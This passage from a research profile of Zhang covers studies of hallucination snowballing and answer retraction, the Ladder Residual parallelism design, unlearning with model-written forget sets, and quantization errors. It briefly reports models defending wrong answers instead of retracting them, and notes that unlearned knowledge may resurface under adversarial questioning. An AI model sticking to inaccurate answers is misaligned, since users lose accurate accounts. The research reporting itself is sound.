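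This favors the second explanation and somewhat changes the 2023 account, in which Zhang and colleagues suggested that models might put consistency ahead of factual accuracy. In Yang and Jia's experiments, knowledge that a model shows in a separate session often does not seem to be active when the model needs it. Their questions ask for names rather than a yes or no, so the explanation may not fully apply to the 9677 example.

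Yang and Jia got Llama 3.1 to retract many more of its wrong answers by training it to state after each answer whether it was correct. On new questions of the same two kinds, it retracted 85% and 90% of its wrong answers, though on the first set the share of retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. Their method is close to the backtracking that Zhang and colleagues had proposed, except that the model only has to reject the wrong answer, not find the right one.

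Yang and Jia left out *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, because these models already retract their answers often. They avoid the early "Yes" or "No", but can still make mistakes partway through their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after this training. In a sample of 200 cases, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. One suspected reason is that the training rewarded only the final answer.

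The type of training seems to affect factual accuracy. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a comparison of 12 pairs of models. All four pairs trained with both worked examples and reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions. Most pairs trained only with reinforcement learning, or only to imitate another model's reasoning, got worse. The data and rewards changed along with the method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The review rates the evidence that unchecked claims build up during reasoning as limited or mixed.

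*PHRBench* (2026) tested how 18 models, including GPT-5.2, handle a false statement placed in the question. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average than with a true statement in the same place, and GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. GPT-5.2's responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so its result is little evidence of what long written reasoning could do. The share of responses that explicitly corrected the false statement ranged from 2% for one small model to 39% for the largest Qwen3 model, and larger models in each family generally corrected it more often. *PHRBench* also describes larger models as more vulnerable because they lose more points. In the Qwen2.5 family, though, the smallest model lost 4.0 points from 24.6% and the largest lost 8.0 from 52.2%, so each lost about a sixth of its original score.

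## Doctoral research at USC and work in industry, 2023–2026

A month after the snowballing paper came out, Zhang began an internship at Amazon Web Services in New York, working on CodeWhisperer, an AI assistant for programmers. From June to September 2023, they designed a transformer for long inputs. Zhang reports in a March 2025 CV that it ran up to six times as fast as an ordinary transformer on inputs of around 16,000 tokens and kept up to 92% of the performance. None of the papers on the CV describes the design.

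Zhang started another internship in May 2024, at Together AI in San Francisco, with Ben Athiwaratkun and Tri Dao as mentors. That August, Zhang began a PhD at USC, advised by Swabha Swayamdipta and Robin Jia. Swayamdipta had been a doctoral student of Chris Dyer and of Noah Smith, Zhang's adviser at Washington, according to USC Dornsife's page *Swabha Swayamdipta*. Jia leads the ALLeGRo Lab, which still listed Zhang as a PhD student in March 2026. Jia also co-wrote the study of when models admit their mistakes.

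Zhang's homepage, as archived in February 2026, lists a current position as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, working on language model architectures. It also lists Zhang as a first-year student, so the text probably dates from before August 2025. Zhang's March 2025 CV doesn't include the DeepMind position, which suggests that it began that spring or summer. A search in December 2026 found no newer account of the position.

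### Ladder Residual

The largest language models need several chips at once. One way to share the work is *tensor parallelism*, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer. Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input *X* by two tables of weights, *A* and *B*. The first of two chips takes half of each table and computes (XA₁)B₁, while the second computes (XA₂)B₂. The result they need is the sum:

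(XA)B = (XA₁)B₁ + (XA₂)B₂.

The two chips must exchange their results to get that sum, and neither can start the next step without it. Each transformer layer contains two such blocks, one for attention and one that processes each token separately, so an 80-layer model stops for 160 exchanges for every token it generates.

In *Ladder-Residual*, Zhang, Mayank Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that these exchanges took up 38% of the running time of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips, even with fast connections. They changed the model so that the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time. The paper appeared at ICML that year. Zhang and Mishra are equal first authors among ten, so Zhang had a larger role in this paper than in the other 2025 papers. Zhang's CV lists the design as part of the work at Together AI.

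The method relies on the *residual connection*, which adds each block's output to a running total instead of replacing what came before. If x_i is the total after block *i*, and h_{i+1} is the calculation in the next block, a standard transformer computes

x_{i+1} = h_{i+1}(x_i) + x_i.

Block *i* + 1 needs x_i as its input, so it has to wait for the chips to finish exchanging the output of block *i*. Ladder Residual gives it the previous total instead:

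x_{i+1} = h_{i+1}(x_{i−1}) + x_i.

Block 6, for example, starts from the total after block 4 while the chips are still exchanging the output of block 5. Both outputs still go into the total, but each block works from a total that is one block out of date. Zhang and colleagues expected this to do little harm because earlier research had found that a single block usually changes the total only slightly.

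The 70-billion-parameter model generated text 29% faster when handling four requests at once and 31% faster with one. Removing communication altogether would have made the one-request case 43% faster, so the method captured nearly three quarters of the possible improvement. Almost all of the gain came from generating the answer, as the time spent processing the prompt fell by only 6%. The method helps more when connections between chips are slower, because communication then takes longer. When the team disabled direct links between the chips, the one-request gain rose to 60%.

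Those tests measured only speed. The evidence on quality comes from much smaller models, because the team did not train a 70-billion-parameter Ladder model. The team trained two sizes of Ladder model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and converted part of an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. *Perplexity* in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

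| Model | Measure | Standard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, from scratch | Average accuracy | 59.98% | 58.92% |
| 1.2B, from scratch | Perplexity | 18.54 | 18.42 |
| 3.5B, from scratch | Average accuracy | 64.11% | 62.91% |
| 3.5B, from scratch | Perplexity | 14.48 | 14.90 |
| 8B, upper half converted | Average score | 56.11 | 57.61 |

Zhang and colleagues call the Ladder models they trained from scratch comparable to standard ones. The Ladder models scored about one point lower on accuracy at both sizes, and at 3.5 billion parameters the Ladder model also had about 3% worse perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would grow at 70 billion parameters. Because Ladder models run faster, it may be fairer to compare them with slightly smaller standard models. Ladder models with about 30% more parameters slightly beat the standard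 ones on accuracy and clearly beat them on perplexity, while still running 27–28% faster. But a larger model costs more to train and takes up more memory.

Converting the 8-billion-parameter model initially cut its score on grade-school mathematics from 85.0 to 10.5. Further training on 3 billion tokens raised that score to 86.8, and the converted model ran 21% faster than the original. When the team converted 20 of the 32 layers instead of 16, the average score recovered only to 53.86. The retrained model had a small lead over the original, but the extra training may have raised the scores by itself, especially on following instructions, where the converted model gained seven points. The comparison doesn't show that the new design is better because it didn't include an unmodified Llama with the same extra training.

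Other researchers have since applied the idea to *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to them and back. Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that Ladder Residual helps only partly here. Attention can start before the last experts' results return, but the model still needs those results to choose the next experts. The paper's design, BRAID, makes that choice using the total from before those results are added, though the experts still receive the updated total. The chips can then collect one set of results and send out the next tokens without a break, while attention runs at the same time.

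On a converted 30-billion-parameter model, BRAID processed prompts up to 1.29 times as fast as the standard design and generated text up to 1.37 times as fast. Zarka and colleagues also trained two smaller models from scratch, which predicted text only 0.5–1% worse than standard versions. These results independently support the claim that a transformer can tolerate slightly outdated inputs, though again not at the largest sizes. *TPHC* (2026) proposes solving the original problem differently, by never adding the chips' partial outputs together.

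### Unlearning with textbooks written by a model

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses knowledge of a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. A developer might want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, or the contents of a copyrighted novel. Retraining the model without the material is usually too expensive. Teaching it to refuse questions leaves the knowledge in place, so a cleverly worded request may still draw it out.

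Most unlearning methods need a *forget set*, a collection of texts that represent the knowledge to be removed. They train the model to do badly on those texts while preserving its performance on ordinary ones. Experts usually assemble the forget set by hand, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write the forget set from only the name of the subject. Zhang is second of five authors on the paper, which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling. The first author, Xiaoyuan Zhu, was an undergraduate in Jia's lab.

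The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, first divides the subject into ten areas. For each area it lists 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800 points. It then writes five textbook chapters on every point. The software splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set. The different levels and areas add variety, since a model that has unlearned only one way of stating a fact may still produce it in another.

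Zhu and colleagues scored the results with a measure they call unlearning utility:

U = −0.5·S_f + 0.5·S_r.

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the unwanted subject, and S_r is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability. A high score requires a large drop in accuracy on the unwanted subject and little or no drop on the general tests.

One test used a model from the company Mistral and an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal numbers when it processes the forget set. The model began with 67.5% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. It ended at 30.9% with either forget set, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. S_f was therefore (30.9 − 67.5) / 67.5, or −54.2%. The reported loss of general ability was 5.2% with the experts' set and 9.43% with the synthetic one, which gives

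- experts' set: 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5
- synthetic set: 27.1 − 4.7 = 22.4

Since a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right, the best realistic score here is about 31, not 100.

The difference between 24.5 and 22.4 may be smaller than it looks. Calculating the losses from the three general test scores printed for these two runs gives only 3.2% and 3.6%, and therefore utilities of 25.5 and 25.3. The same calculation reproduces the reported losses for the other two unlearning methods on Mistral, so the printed results for one of the tests under RMU may be wrong.

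The results were much less favorable on Llama 3. With RMU, the experts' set scored 28.4 and the synthetic set 15.5. The synthetic set did not harm general ability, but it lowered biosecurity accuracy only from 71.0% to 49.2%, so the model kept much of the knowledge. The experts' set lowered accuracy to 27.8%.

Across both models and three unlearning methods, the synthetic biosecurity set averaged 17.8, compared with 22.4 for the experts' set. On cybersecurity the synthetic set was ahead, 17.3 to 15.0, but only because one run with the experts' set nearly destroyed Mistral's ability to do arithmetic. The synthetic set's clearest advantage was on Harry Potter, where it averaged 28.1, compared with 15.9 for excerpts from the novels. Several rows of that table don't add up, but correcting them would not reverse the gap. The method looks like a good substitute when no expert set exists, and a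 somewhat worse one for biosecurity, where mistakes could matter most.

In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) object that GPT-4o-mini may not contain the same knowledge as the model being unlearned. Their system, BiForget, uses the target model to generate its own forget set and adds prompts to draw out knowledge that ordinary questions miss. On Harry Potter, they report more relevant and varied text with half as much data. Zhu and colleagues had already tried using textbooks generated by the target model, with mixed results. Mistral's were as good as GPT-4o-mini's or better, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity set.

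Xu and colleagues also warn that a model can retain knowledge after unlearning and reveal it under adversarial questioning. Low multiple-choice accuracy does not rule this out, because it shows only that the model no longer picks the right answer in that format. A determined person's failed attempt to recover the information would be stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Compression and training data

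Zhang was also second author of two 2025 papers on making models more efficient to run and train. The first is about *quantization*, storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Going from the usual 16 bits per weight to four cuts the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model from about 140 gigabytes to 35. The loss of precision does little harm on average but makes the model much worse on some inputs.

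In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (EMNLP 2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 10,000 web documents, measuring how much worse each model predicted the text after quantization. Across 50 pairs of quantization methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear match. For the smallest model, the average was 0.66. Switching methods therefore often fails to help with a document that the first method handles badly, and the cause probably lies in the original model.

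The likely cause involves the same running total that Ladder Residual changes. Documents with large errors tended to have smaller numbers in that total in the later layers. The transformer rescales the total before each block, which tended to give those documents larger numbers than the rest. Larger numbers amplify the rounding errors in the weights, and the damage builds up from layer to layer. Chang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and much of their evidence is correlational. In a more direct test, restoring the original 16-bit weights in the later layers helped only a little, but restoring the correct output of one component in each layer removed much of the damage. Unusual documents and questions about obscure subjects were not the worst affected, contrary to what earlier studies of compression had suggested.

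The other paper, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is about choosing examples for *instruction tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from sample requests and good responses. Researchers had mostly tested automatic selection methods on pools of 100,000 to 200,000 examples, while developers may choose from millions. The team compared pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples, selecting 10,000 each time. Zhang is the second of five authors.

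Four of the seven methods tested on both pools did worse with the larger one, even though it contains more good examples. Three elaborate methods did worse than random selection on either pool. The best method, RDS+, raised its average from 46.4 to 50.5 with the larger pool. It runs each candidate through the model that is to be trained and compares the resulting internal numbers with those for a few sample questions from the target task. The three methods that did worse than random selection use no such samples, which gives RDS+ an advantage. But two other methods that did use them, with separate models to judge similarity, scored only 41.6 and 46.4 on the large pool. Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to choose 326,000 examples for seven tasks at once, and the result beat a mixture of the same size that people had assembled.

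### Published statements on safety

Zhang's homepage lists three aims for studying the internals of language models. The first is to get desired behavior through *activation engineering*, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it runs. The second is to find redundant components to guide compression. The third is to "investigate when and why a model might fail". All three are somewhat relevant to safety, but Zhang doesn't present them as a safety program.

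The Ladder Residual paper ends with ICML's standard impact statement that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Many papers at the conference use this wording, so it is weak evidence of what any of the ten authors thinks.

In the unlearning paper, Zhu and colleagues warn that a model with enough knowledge of biosecurity could help someone produce biological weapons, and that models can reveal private or copyrighted material from their training data. They present automatic forget sets as a way to respond quickly when new risks appear. The paper has five authors and doesn't distinguish Zhang's views from the others'. A search in December 2026 found no essay or interview by Zhang on AI risk or governance.
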